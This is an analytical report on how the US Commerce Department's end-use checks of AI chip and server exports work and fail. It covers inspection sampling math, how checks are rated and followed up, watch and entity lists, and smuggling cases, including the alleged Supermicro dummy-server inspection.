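How long the boxes have been there also matters. Accelerators lose value as newer models appear, so a buyer that stores tens of millions of dollars' worth for a year loses money every month. If the explanation for the delay is weak, the officer should open some boxes on the spot and return once the servers are due to be running.

### How many servers to check

An officer can't open or test every server at a large site, but a random sample can give a good answer if the test is sound. CNAS gives a formula for the number of inspections, which works for servers at one site as well as for chips around the world:

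n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − m/N)

Here n is the number of servers to check, p is the desired chance of finding at least one gap, m is the number missing, N is the number that should be there, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a buyer should have 2,107 servers, and 105 of them, or about 5%, are missing. The total is the number of units in a 2025 company audit that the Supermicro defendants allegedly staged with dummy servers, as Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reported, but the 105 is invented. For a 95% chance of finding a gap:

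n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 105/2,107) ≈ 58.6

The officer therefore needs to check 59 servers. Each serial number drawn from the list has about a 95% chance of belonging to a server that is still there, and the chance of drawing 59 of those in a row is about 5%. Reading 59 labels on unpacked servers might take two hours, plus the time to drive between buildings.

The result holds only if the officer chooses the serial numbers at random, the buyer does not know the choice in advance, and the test can tell a real server from a substitute. If the officer only reads labels and the buyer has copied every label onto a dummy, the chance of detection is zero whether the officer checks 59 servers or all 2,107.

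A buyer may never receive a visit, so the chance of detection also has to include the chance that one takes place. The last column of the table assumes a 20% chance of a visit purely to show the arithmetic, since BIS does not publish the odds for AI sites. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS selected about one in 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification between fiscal 2020 and 2024, but a large order of AI servers should be much more likely to be selected than an average export.

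| Missing from 2,107 servers | Chance that a sound check of 59 finds a gap | Same, with an assumed 20% chance of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 21 | 45% | 9% |
| 105 | 95% | 19% |
| 211 | 99.8% | 20% |
| Any number, with every label copied and only labels read | 0% | 0% |

Once the officer is checking 59 servers properly, checking more adds very little to the chance of catching a loss of 5% or more. BIS would gain more by visiting more sites. Raising the chance of a visit from 20% to 40% would double the chance of catching the loss of 105 servers, from 19% to 38%. Checking all 2,107 servers without making more visits would raise it only to 20%.

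Small losses are harder to detect. An officer who wanted a 95% chance of noticing that 21 servers were missing would need to check about 280, and noticing a single missing server would require checking nearly all of them. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what the controls are for. CNAS argued that an inspection program needs to detect smuggling on the scale of a large AI cluster, not every stolen chip. But 21 servers hold 168 accelerators, and several small losses at different sites could add up to a useful cluster.

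When time is short, a sensible plan would be to read 59 labels, which catches missing servers, and then open or run as many of those 59 servers as time allows. If the buyer has shipped everything to China and filled the warehouse with dummies, opening one box is enough to expose the substitution, provided that the officer chooses the box. If the buyer has replaced only 5% of its servers, opening 10 at random gives about a 40% chance of finding a substitute.

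### One visit covers one day

Even a perfect inspection shows only that the servers were there during the visit. The buyer can sell them the next day, and after a favorable visit may reasonably expect that no one will return soon.

The figures in the table above apply if the servers are already gone when the officer arrives. If a dishonest buyer is instead equally likely to sell them on any day of a two-year period, and a single visit is equally likely to fall on any day of it, the visit comes before the sale half the time and finds nothing wrong. With the assumed 20% chance of a visit, the chance of catching the loss of 105 servers then falls from 19% to a little under 10%. It falls to zero if the buyer deliberately waits until after the visit to sell.

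If the officer visits a buyer's three warehouses on three different days, the buyer can also move the same boxes each night so the officer counts them again. Recording serial numbers at every stop makes this harder, since the same number shouldn't appear twice, but the buyer could still change the stickers. Visiting all three warehouses on one day or putting numbered tamper-evident seals on the boxes already counted would be safer, though the seals would need the owner's consent.

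The officer can use records to check what happened before the visit, but not to learn what the buyer will do next. Electricity bills show whether the site has used power steadily since the servers arrived. Customer invoices should show computing time sold each month, and the manufacturer's repair records show whether the servers have needed parts and where technicians fitted them. The manufacturer's records are the best of these because the buyer doesn't write them.

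Only a later visit can show whether the servers are still there. It can be shorter than the first because the officer already knows the building and has the list of serial numbers. The officer should ask to see some servers that were checked on the first visit and some that were not. If the officer asked only for the ones already checked, a buyer could keep those 59 servers and sell the other 2,048.

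## Rating a check and acting on the result

The officer who conducts an end-use check can only recommend a rating. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts* (2020), a specialist in Washington then gives the check a preliminary rating based on all the available information, and a supervisor reviews it and makes the final decision.

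This arrangement is useful because the specialist may have license records or intelligence reports that the officer never saw, and a second reader may notice that a manager's explanation doesn't fit the invoices. But the rating can change twice after the visit, and BIS doesn't seem to require staff to record why. In May 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS require staff to document any change to a final rating and explain any decision not to take a recommended action.

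Under BIS guidance, specialists have 10 days after receiving the officer's results to send a favorable check to the supervisor for closing, and five days for an unfavorable or unverified one. The shorter deadline makes sense because those two ratings are supposed to lead to further action.

### What each rating sets in motion

| Rating | What the specialist must do | What else may follow |
|---|---|---|
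| Favorable | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | Add the parties to the internal watch list and open an investigative lead | A criminal or administrative case |
| Unverified | Add the parties to the internal watch list | Nomination to the public Unverified List |

An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry that BIS special agents use to find out whether someone broke the rules and whether to open a case.

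BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis uses its watch list to flag license applicants for closer review. This makes the list a weak tool against buyers who need no license. Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company could fail a check, go on the watch list and still order more AI servers without applying for a license. The new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries makes watch list entries for companies there much more useful.

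BIS guidance does not require a lead after an unverified rating, so the rules as written are easier on a buyer who hides the evidence. In the Johor example, the invoice for the 40 servers sold to Hong Kong would prompt an inquiry. If the manager destroys the invoice and says the servers are out for repair, the specialist may only have to add the company to the watch list. A specialist can presumably open a lead anyway, and should when tens of millions of dollars' worth of accelerators are missing.

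### How the Unverified List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Unverified List for companies it has doubts about but can't prove much against. Its *Revisions to the Unverified List (UVL)* (2015) explains that a failed check indicates a risk of diversion, but BIS may not have enough information to put the company on the Entity List.

A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, with three restrictions. It loses access to license exceptions. The exporter must file an electronic export record for every shipment to it, which at least gives specialists records to search. And if the goods need no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the company.

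eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, a continuously updated online copy of the rule, sets out what the statement must contain. The company gives its full address and declares the end use, end user and final country. It agrees not to send the goods anywhere the EAR prohibit. It also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on any controlled goods from the last five years, and to hand over its records. One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties.

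The promise to cooperate is useful because it reaches back much further than the 180 days BIS reportedly gets under its understanding with China. But a Chinese company can't promise that its government will let the officer in. The rest of the statement has the same weakness as the end-user statements that buyers sign for a license, since a company willing to lie about its servers will also lie on this form.

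The commercial damage of being on the Unverified List may be worse than the legal restrictions. Many sellers use software that checks customers against government lists. Steptoe's *Recent Unverified List (UVL) Designations in China and Elsewhere* notes that many stop dealing with a company when the software flags it as being on the Unverified List, which the law firm attributes to uncertainty about what the list means and how to comply. An established distributor could lose much of its business this way.

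A company usually gets off the list by passing a pre-license check or post-shipment verification. It can send BIS evidence that it is legitimate, but BIS normally has to complete the check before a deputy assistant secretary decides. If the host government prevents the check, BIS can accept another way of verifying the company.

### How the Entity List differs

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
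|---|---|---|
| Ground for listing | BIS could not confirm that the company is legitimate and reliable | Specific facts suggest that it acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so |
| Who decides | BIS | A committee of several departments |
| Effect on trade | No license exceptions, plus extra paperwork | A license for the goods named in the entry, often everything under the EAR, which BIS usually refuses |
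| Way off | Usually a completed check | A committee decision that the company no longer poses the risk |

A company can also be put on the Entity List for obstructing a check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *License requirements that apply to entities* covers refusing entry, giving false information, and stalling or evading in a way that makes a check "inaccurate or useless". A buyer that showed an officer fake servers would clearly qualify. BIS would have to link the deception to the failure of the check, but not prove where the real servers went. This is much easier to prove than diversion, which is useful for AI chips because missing servers may be in another country by the time anyone looks for them.

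The Entity List can also include addresses with a high risk of diversion. Any company using such an address then needs a license. This makes it harder for shell companies to escape a listing by registering again under a new name in the same office.

BIS used the obstruction rule in October 2024, when it added 26 parties to the Entity List, some of them for avoiding end-use checks (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Most of the 26 were in Pakistan, and BIS accused many of those of buying goods for a Pakistani organization already on the list.

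A company can move from the Unverified List to the Entity List without having failed a check. Yangtze Memory Technologies made that move in ten weeks in late 2022, but according to *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*, BIS added most of the entities in that round for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernization.

### What the Russia results can show

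The 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus are the best public record of how BIS rates its visits.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

BIS's "almost 20 percent" combines the unfavorable and unverified checks, and only 5.6% of all checks were unfavorable. In its letter, BIS called the combined group "non-favorable" and explained the term. In their summary of the letter, the auditors wrongly say that nearly 20% had "unfavorable outcomes", so anyone who reads only the summary will think BIS found more than three times as many violations as it did.

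Neither percentage is a diversion rate. Specialists picked these shipments because they looked risky, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary trade. An unfavorable rating can also mean that the buyer kept the goods but broke a license condition. Some favorable ratings may be wrong, particularly where the officer never saw the item. Assuming the other ratings were correct, the true share of these checks with violations would be 5.6% if every unverified company was honest and 19.5% if none was. BIS's figure is close to the top of that range.

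Unfavorable ratings rose from about 1% of checks in fiscal 2022 to about 7% in fiscal 2023. The ratings alone don't show why. Specialists may have become better at choosing targets, or there may have been more diversion to find, since the strict controls on Russia began only in February 2022.

Just under a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 by Blue Lantern, the State Department's similar program for weapons exports, were unfavorable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. This doesn't show that BIS's officers are worse at finding violations, because the two programs check different goods and targets and may define "unfavorable" differently.

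### Missing records and missing follow-up

Missing records in 111 of the 157 files also make the ratings less reliable. Specialists sometimes left out photographs, emails or shipping documents when they sent a check to the supervisor, who then had to rely on the officer's summary. In seven cases the summary is missing too, so nobody can tell whether the rating was right. The missing records would also hinder an agent trying to build a case several years later.

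Specialists also opened no investigative leads for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. BIS officials agreed that the specialists should have done so, and said they had either taken some other action or not been properly overseen.

The record was worse for the 94 unverified checks, all of which should have led to a watch list entry.

| When the watch list entry came | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both |
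|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| 60 to 180 days after closing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More than a year | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Never | 7 | 8 | 15 |

BIS told the auditors that an entry should follow within days. The slowest entry took 706 days, and specialists made 19 of the entries only after the auditors asked about them. The 26 timely entries may include some that took several weeks, since the auditors' next category starts at 60 days.

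BIS blamed the delays on its workload at the height of the Russia sanctions. This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the figures well. BIS made almost three times as many of these checks in fiscal 2023 as in fiscal 2022, yet a third of the unverified ones led to a timely entry, up from about a seventh. The entries for 2022 may have fallen due just as the workload grew.

None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 led to a company going on the public list, and only 8 of the 65 in fiscal 2023 did. BIS guidance leaves nomination to the specialist's judgment, so a low number of listings is not a failure in itself. But specialists told the auditors they should have nominated the parties in 19 of the unlisted cases.

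The omission of the Hong Kong company with no premises is hard to excuse. The export control officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover. A seller searching for the company's name would have found no warning from the end-use check, although a US official had established that its office didn't exist.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found similar gaps in its June 2026 audit of China and Hong Kong. Besides the 23 verifications that officers never carried out, the auditors found 76 that were still open. Most were finished visits that specialists had not rated and submitted for closing. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists had not opened leads for five checks and had not put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks on the watch list. Until the file is closed,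 a license reviewer can be unable to tell a company that failed a visit from one that never had a visit.

### What BIS has done since the audits

BIS fixed some individual cases during the audit. For the 13 Chinese cases, it added the parties to the watch list, opened leads, or did both. It also put internal alerts on the companies it had never visited.

BIS has not yet made most of the wider changes it promised. In March 2026, it agreed to rewrite its guidance, retrain specialists and supervisors, and program the case system so that supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check. In May, it agreed to monitor each verification from approval to closing and to report the outcomes regularly to the assistant secretary. It objected to the auditors' conclusion that its enforcement on China was inadequate, because they had examined only end-use checks. It also blamed the previous administration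 for the weaknesses, but the audit period began in October 2019, during President Trump's first term.

The auditors asked for detailed action plans within 60 days, which meant early July for the Russia audit and late August for the China one. Neither plan appears to be public, and no published evidence yet shows that follow-up has improved. The software may take longest to fix, because BIS intends to overhaul its computer systems as a whole rather than add alerts for overdue checks to the case system. In the meantime, supervisors could refuse to close an unfavorable or unverified check until they have seen the watch list entry and, where required, the lead, and doing so would add a few minutes per file.

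### AI chip buyers on the lists

BIS is not known to have publicly listed any AI chip buyer because of a failed check. In April 2025, it added 18 parties to the Unverified List, according to *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025). Five were in China and the rest in Finland, Turkey, Kazakhstan, Italy and the United Kingdom, a pattern that looks more like trade with Russia than AI chip smuggling. BIS also removed five parties. Four had passed verification, and the fifth had moved to the Entity List, according to PRIA's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List*.

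The closest case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in unusual detail in a joint statement in November. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police conducted an end-use check at the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement does not include a rating for the check.

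BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the visit. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any chips were diverted or that the check failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the six is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies ever diverting restricted chips. The companies now need a license for any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial.

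Seventeen months is a long time in the life of an AI chip. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but other sellers had no listing to warn them. The government may have waited to protect the criminal investigation, which would be reasonable, but it has not said so.

The listing also would not automatically cover a new company set up by Megaspeed. BIS had to name the seven companies individually because its rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties is suspended. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extends that suspension until January 10, 2027.

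Politics can delay a listing even after the responsible officials have agreed on it. By June 2026, the interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese firms to the Entity List, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). No public evidence connects those firms with failed checks, but listing a Chinese AI chip buyer that blocked an inspection would require the same approval and might be delayed for the same reason.

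## The inspection allegedly staged with dummy Supermicro servers

In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer carried out a post-shipment verification of AI servers that a Southeast Asian company said it was storing in a warehouse. Prosecutors allege that the servers had already gone to China and that the boxes held non-working replicas, or dummy servers. This appears to be the only public case in which a buyer allegedly used fakes to get through an end-use check of AI servers.

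The case is *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun*, in federal court in Manhattan. All three defendants had ties to Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is at large. Most of what is known comes from the March 2026 indictment, and no jury has yet considered its allegations.

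### $2.5 billion of servers for one customer

The scheme began around October 2023, according to the indictment as described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers that were actually intended for customers in China. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. According to the Justice Department, neither the defendants nor Supermicro ever had a license to send them to China.

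Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At the price of $300,000 per server assumed earlier, that would be more than 8,000 servers.

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growth fairly early. Company-1 accounted for nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending in June 2024 and was at one point Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). In October 2024, Supermicro audited the customer and temporarily paused shipments. It paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get such holds lifted.

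The largest known losses came next, between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. That is about 1,700 servers, or more than 200 tonnes of freight.

Prosecutors have not named Company-1. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it is OBON, a Bangkok-based company, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company in this case. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Reporters could not reach OBON for comment. If Company-1 is OBON, the AI Diffusion Rule may explain the rush in the spring. The rule, which BIS later withdrew, was about to require licenses for chips going to Thailand.

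### The August 2025 audit

In the summer of 2025, Supermicro's compliance team ordered another review of Company-1. Sun allegedly prepared by setting up dummy servers in the warehouses where the real ones were supposed to be. The Justice Department says there were thousands of dummies.

The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that Chang found a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access to the sites. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, Company-1 allegedly paid for an auditor's entertainment elsewhere during the visit, and Sun, who is accused of staging the dummy servers, allegedly sent the auditor photographs and videos he had taken of them.

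Even if all 2,107 servers had been real, somebody should have asked where the rest of Company-1's servers were. At $300,000 each, the 2,107 would be worth about $630 million, or a quarter of what Company-1 bought over the two years. Even at $500,000 each, they would account for less than half. The audit may have covered only certain orders or warehouses, and some of the other servers could have been running in a data center.

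### The December inspection

Bloomberg reports that BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 several days after the August audit, and that the request was still in effect when prosecutors brought the indictment the following March. TechRadar instead reports that BIS first told Supermicro that Company-1 was diverting servers, and that the hold came after a second audit that also involved dummies. In both versions, BIS had reason to suspect Company-1 before the hold.

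Some of the dummies from August allegedly reappeared in December, when the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases. On December 18, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker in a warehouse, according to EconoTimes. They allegedly took the dummies out of their boxes, used the hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers, and packed the dummies back into Supermicro boxes.

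Prosecutors say Sun also attended the inspection and answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. He allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer about the stored servers.

Judging by the preparations, the people staging the warehouse seem to have expected an inspector to look at the boxes, perhaps open a few, and read the serial numbers. They apparently did not expect anyone to turn a server on, since a non-working replica would have failed immediately.

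### What the officer concluded is not public

The Justice Department has not disclosed what the Commerce officer saw or concluded, whether the officer opened any boxes, how many serial numbers the officer read, or how BIS rated the check. The department describes the staging as an "attempt to pass" the inspection, which leaves open whether the attempt worked.

Good circumstantial evidence suggests that the government was already investigating. BIS had apparently asked for the hold almost four months earlier. Prosecutors filed the indictment on March 17, 2026, only 89 days after the recording, whereas BIS cases generally take four or five years. The indictment covers two years of orders, payments, shipments and encrypted messages, which investigators probably could not have gathered in three months.

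Even if an investigation was open, the officer may not have recognized the fakes. Investigators may have kept what they knew from the officer, or the officer may have had suspicions but no way to test them. The officer may also have recognized the dummies at once, and the visit may have helped prosecutors bring charges.

Public sources do not show whether the dummies deceived the officer or whether the inspection was part of an investigation already under way, and both could be true. Knowing where the recordings came from would help settle this, but the Justice Department has not said whose cameras they were or when investigators obtained the footage. The officer could have left satisfied if the footage came from the warehouse's ordinary security cameras and investigators got it weeks later, but the inspection was closer to a trap if investigators were already watching the warehouse.

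Until that is known, the case is weak evidence about how often end-use checks fail. It does not establish that the check was defeated with a hair dryer, as critics might argue, or that it caught a smuggler, as BIS might.

### The pleas and the trial

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The first three were in the March indictment. Under a plea agreement that EconoTimes dates to November 12, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027.

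The plea strengthens the case because one of the people allegedly filmed in the warehouse has admitted taking part in the scheme. It does not prove the charges against Liaw or Chang, or confirm every detail in the indictment.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count. The trial was to begin in November 2026. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that in June the court moved it to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defense. On December 1, EconoTimes reported that Liaw is due in court on May 3, 2027. That may be a new trial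 date or a separate hearing.

Reports about Chang also conflict. The Justice Department called him a fugitive in March, Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, and Constantin reported in October that he had not appeared in court. He reportedly lives in Taiwan.

If Liaw's case goes to trial, the Commerce officer or Sun may have to describe the inspection under oath, which would probably be the public's best chance to learn what happened in the warehouse.

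### How Supermicro and Nvidia responded

Supermicro is not a defendant. On the day the indictment became public, it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of the company's policies and compliance controls. Liaw has since left the company. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that Supermicro was itself a victim.

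In August 2026, Supermicro announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. The company dismissed or disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company released few details. Outsiders therefore can't judge how thorough the investigation was. The Securities and Exchange Commission has demanded documents about the customer in the indictment, and Taiwanese prosecutors have brought a separate case over Supermicro servers.

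An earlier investigation gives reason to be careful with internal reviews of this kind. In 2024, a Supermicro board member examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut notes that the alleged scheme was running at the time. It isn't clear whether any of the transactions involved Company-1, and a review of so few could easily have missed the scheme.

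Nvidia is not a defendant either. It told Bloomberg that its partners must commit to strict compliance "at every level" and that its own diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. It has since reportedly tightened its checks on servers (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

### What could have exposed the dummies

The defendants allegedly had to get past six safeguards, most of which relied on information that they or the buyer controlled.

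| Safeguard | How the defendants or the buyer allegedly got past it | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End-user papers | False records named Company-1 as the user | Contracts with, and payments from, the people who would use the servers |
| Data center leases | Chang helped produce false ones | Confirmation from the landlord and the electricity company |
| Supermicro's holds on shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to remove them | A rule that nobody in sales can lift a hold |
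| Supermicro's audit | A "friendly" auditor, and pictures from Sun | An outside auditor who goes in person and chooses which servers to test |
| Labels and serial numbers | Stickers moved onto dummies | A server that runs, or serial numbers on the boards inside |
| The interview | Sun posed as a law firm's assistant | Proof of identity, and a call to the law firm |

Checking the electricity supply would have been the simplest way to test the leases. At 10 kilowatts each, the 2,107 servers counted in August would need about 21 megawatts, and all $2.5 billion worth would need about 80 megawatts, not counting cooling. A data center that size has a large grid connection that the electricity company knows about. An analyst in Washington could have asked for proof of the connection before anyone traveled.

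The case also complicates the advice to rely on the manufacturer's records, because prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the manufacturer and a manager in its Taiwan office of running the scheme. Such insiders could warn the buyer about a visit or pass on the serial numbers an inspector would look for. BIS should therefore request these records from a seller's compliance or manufacturing staff, rather than from the people who made the sale, and compare some of them with the chipmaker's records. The comparison would take little time, since a few dozen serial numbers would be enough.

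BIS could also make staging harder by asking to see everything a buyer has bought. The alleged use of the hair dryer suggests that the dummies needed different serial numbers in December than in August, perhaps because the Commerce check covered different orders. If so, an officer with the August list could have asked to see those 2,107 servers as well, and the people staging the warehouse would have needed enough dummies for both lists at once.

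The most damaging public evidence in the case is surveillance footage. An officer cannot demand such footage but can ask the warehouse's owner for it, along with the gate log and loading dock records. These could have shown hundreds of crates leaving in May and people relabeling boxes the night before the inspection, both of which would have been hard to explain.

It would also help to know who is answering the questions. Lawyers often attend inspections for good reasons, so an assistant from a law firm would not have looked strange. But a legal assistant would not normally know when the servers arrived or when they would be installed. The officer could have noted the assistant's name, called the firm on a number found independently, and asked the warehouse workers the practical questions.

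Even a perfect inspection in December would have come too late to stop the largest known shipments, which had allegedly left seven months earlier. The hold on new shipments probably did more than the inspection to limit the losses, and BIS could request it without sending anyone to the warehouse.

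## How other diverted AI chips were found or missed

Apart from the Supermicro prosecution, six cases of admitted, alleged or suspected AI chip diversion have enough public detail to examine how they came to light. No end-use check is known to have started any of them. In at least two, US officials did make a visit to look for the foreign buyer. They were already suspicious before the visit in the Megaspeed case, and it isn't clear whether the visit or the investigation came first in the ALX Solutions case.

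| Case | Declared end user | Route | Value | What revealed it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Megaspeed itself | Suspected onward shipment to China | About $4.6 billion imported; the diverted share, if any, is unknown | Commerce's own monitoring, followed by an end-use check | Entity List; no announced charges |
| Houston (Hsu, Gong and Yuan) | A US company, then a Thai one | Singapore to Hong Kong; later Canada | At least $160 million shipped or attempted | Detention in Atlanta, then a tip | One guilty plea, two not guilty pleas |
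| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | Buyers in Singapore and elsewhere | Singapore and Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | First lead unknown; the evidence includes payment records and an officer's findings in Singapore | Charges against two people |
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | Janford, as the US buyer | Malaysia and Thailand | Nearly $3.9 million in payments from China | First lead unknown; the evidence includes payment records | Charges against four people |
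| Taiwan (B300 servers) | Not known | Taiwan to China | Roughly $22 million at $300,000 a server | First lead unknown | Indictment of nine people |
| Singapore fraud case | Buyers who promised not to pass the servers on | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | More than $390 million | Anonymous tip | Charges against three people |

The column on what revealed each case is the least certain, because prosecutors have to describe the evidence for their charges but not what first made an agent suspicious.

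### What the inspectors saw at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, is by far the largest case and the least settled. It imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth $4.6 billion, according to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a Crypto News Navigator repost of Bloomberg's findings from December 2025. Those GPUs would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, which would need at least 170 megawatts to run all at once, not counting cooling.

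The Departments of Commerce and Justice say Commerce's "proactive monitoring" turned up suspicious activity in 2024. Agents made their end-use check the following June, but the departments have not released a chip count, the locations visited or the result. The locations matter because agents could question Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, at its Singapore office, but they would have had to go to data centers and warehouses to count servers. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, reports that only two employees were at the Singapore office when reporters visited on a weekday.

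When Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they found only a few thousand GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200's. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of GPUs in storage matched the number unaccounted for.

Nvidia's public statements became slightly more cautious. In mid-November 2025, it said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later, it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again.

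The 136,000 figure may include older models that Nvidia's staff counted separately. Buyers also often store new chips until a data center is ready, but Nvidia has not published its warehouse count. Subtracting a few thousand from 136,000 therefore doesn't show how many chips are missing.

Singapore's police also investigated Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful.

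Megaspeed is therefore still only suspected of diversion. At the June 2025 check, the agents may have found a shortage and kept it secret for the criminal case, found the servers in place, or been unable to tell whether any were missing.

Whatever the agents found, Megaspeed was still receiving chips months after the check. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Bloomberg's investigation found that another batch of Blackwell chips arrived in November. *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), an article in the activist outlet YAC News, draws on trade records to put Megaspeed's purchases at $4.8 billion or more through February 2026. Some of these goods may have been ordered before June, but an Entity List entry would have required a license for the chips delivered after the check.

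### The Houston case

The Houston case is the best documented of the six, and a check abroad played no known part in it. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used a shell company, Hao Global, to order more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

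The first shipment got through. In October 2024, Hsu bought 60 circuit boards for $10.8 million, or 480 chips at eight H100s to a board. Hsu told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

The second order was for 300 boards, and this time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. In February 2025, BIS agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta, which was to be 32 boards worth about $6 million at the order's average price. It is not clear why the agents chose that shipment. A visit to the Thai company might have exposed the same lie, but the sale needed no license at the time, so there could be no pre-license check.

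On March 14, about a month after the Atlanta detention, Hsu's company arranged to collect more GPUs from its supplier's distribution center, according to an affidavit by BIS special agent Tyler Fox attached to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025). Agents may have let the purchases continue so that they could trace the rest of the network, or they may not yet have worked out who was behind the detained shipment. If BIS simply failed to warn Lenovo, it missed a good chance to stop further purchases.

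The ring then began using warehouses near New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan. A shipping company described goods as "adapters" in its export filings, left the classification number blank and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. A specialist searching export records for AI chips by classification number would have missed these shipments. But the filings listed a freight company's premises as the final destination, which is one of BIS's older warning signs. A computer could also have searched for valuable electronics with no classification number.

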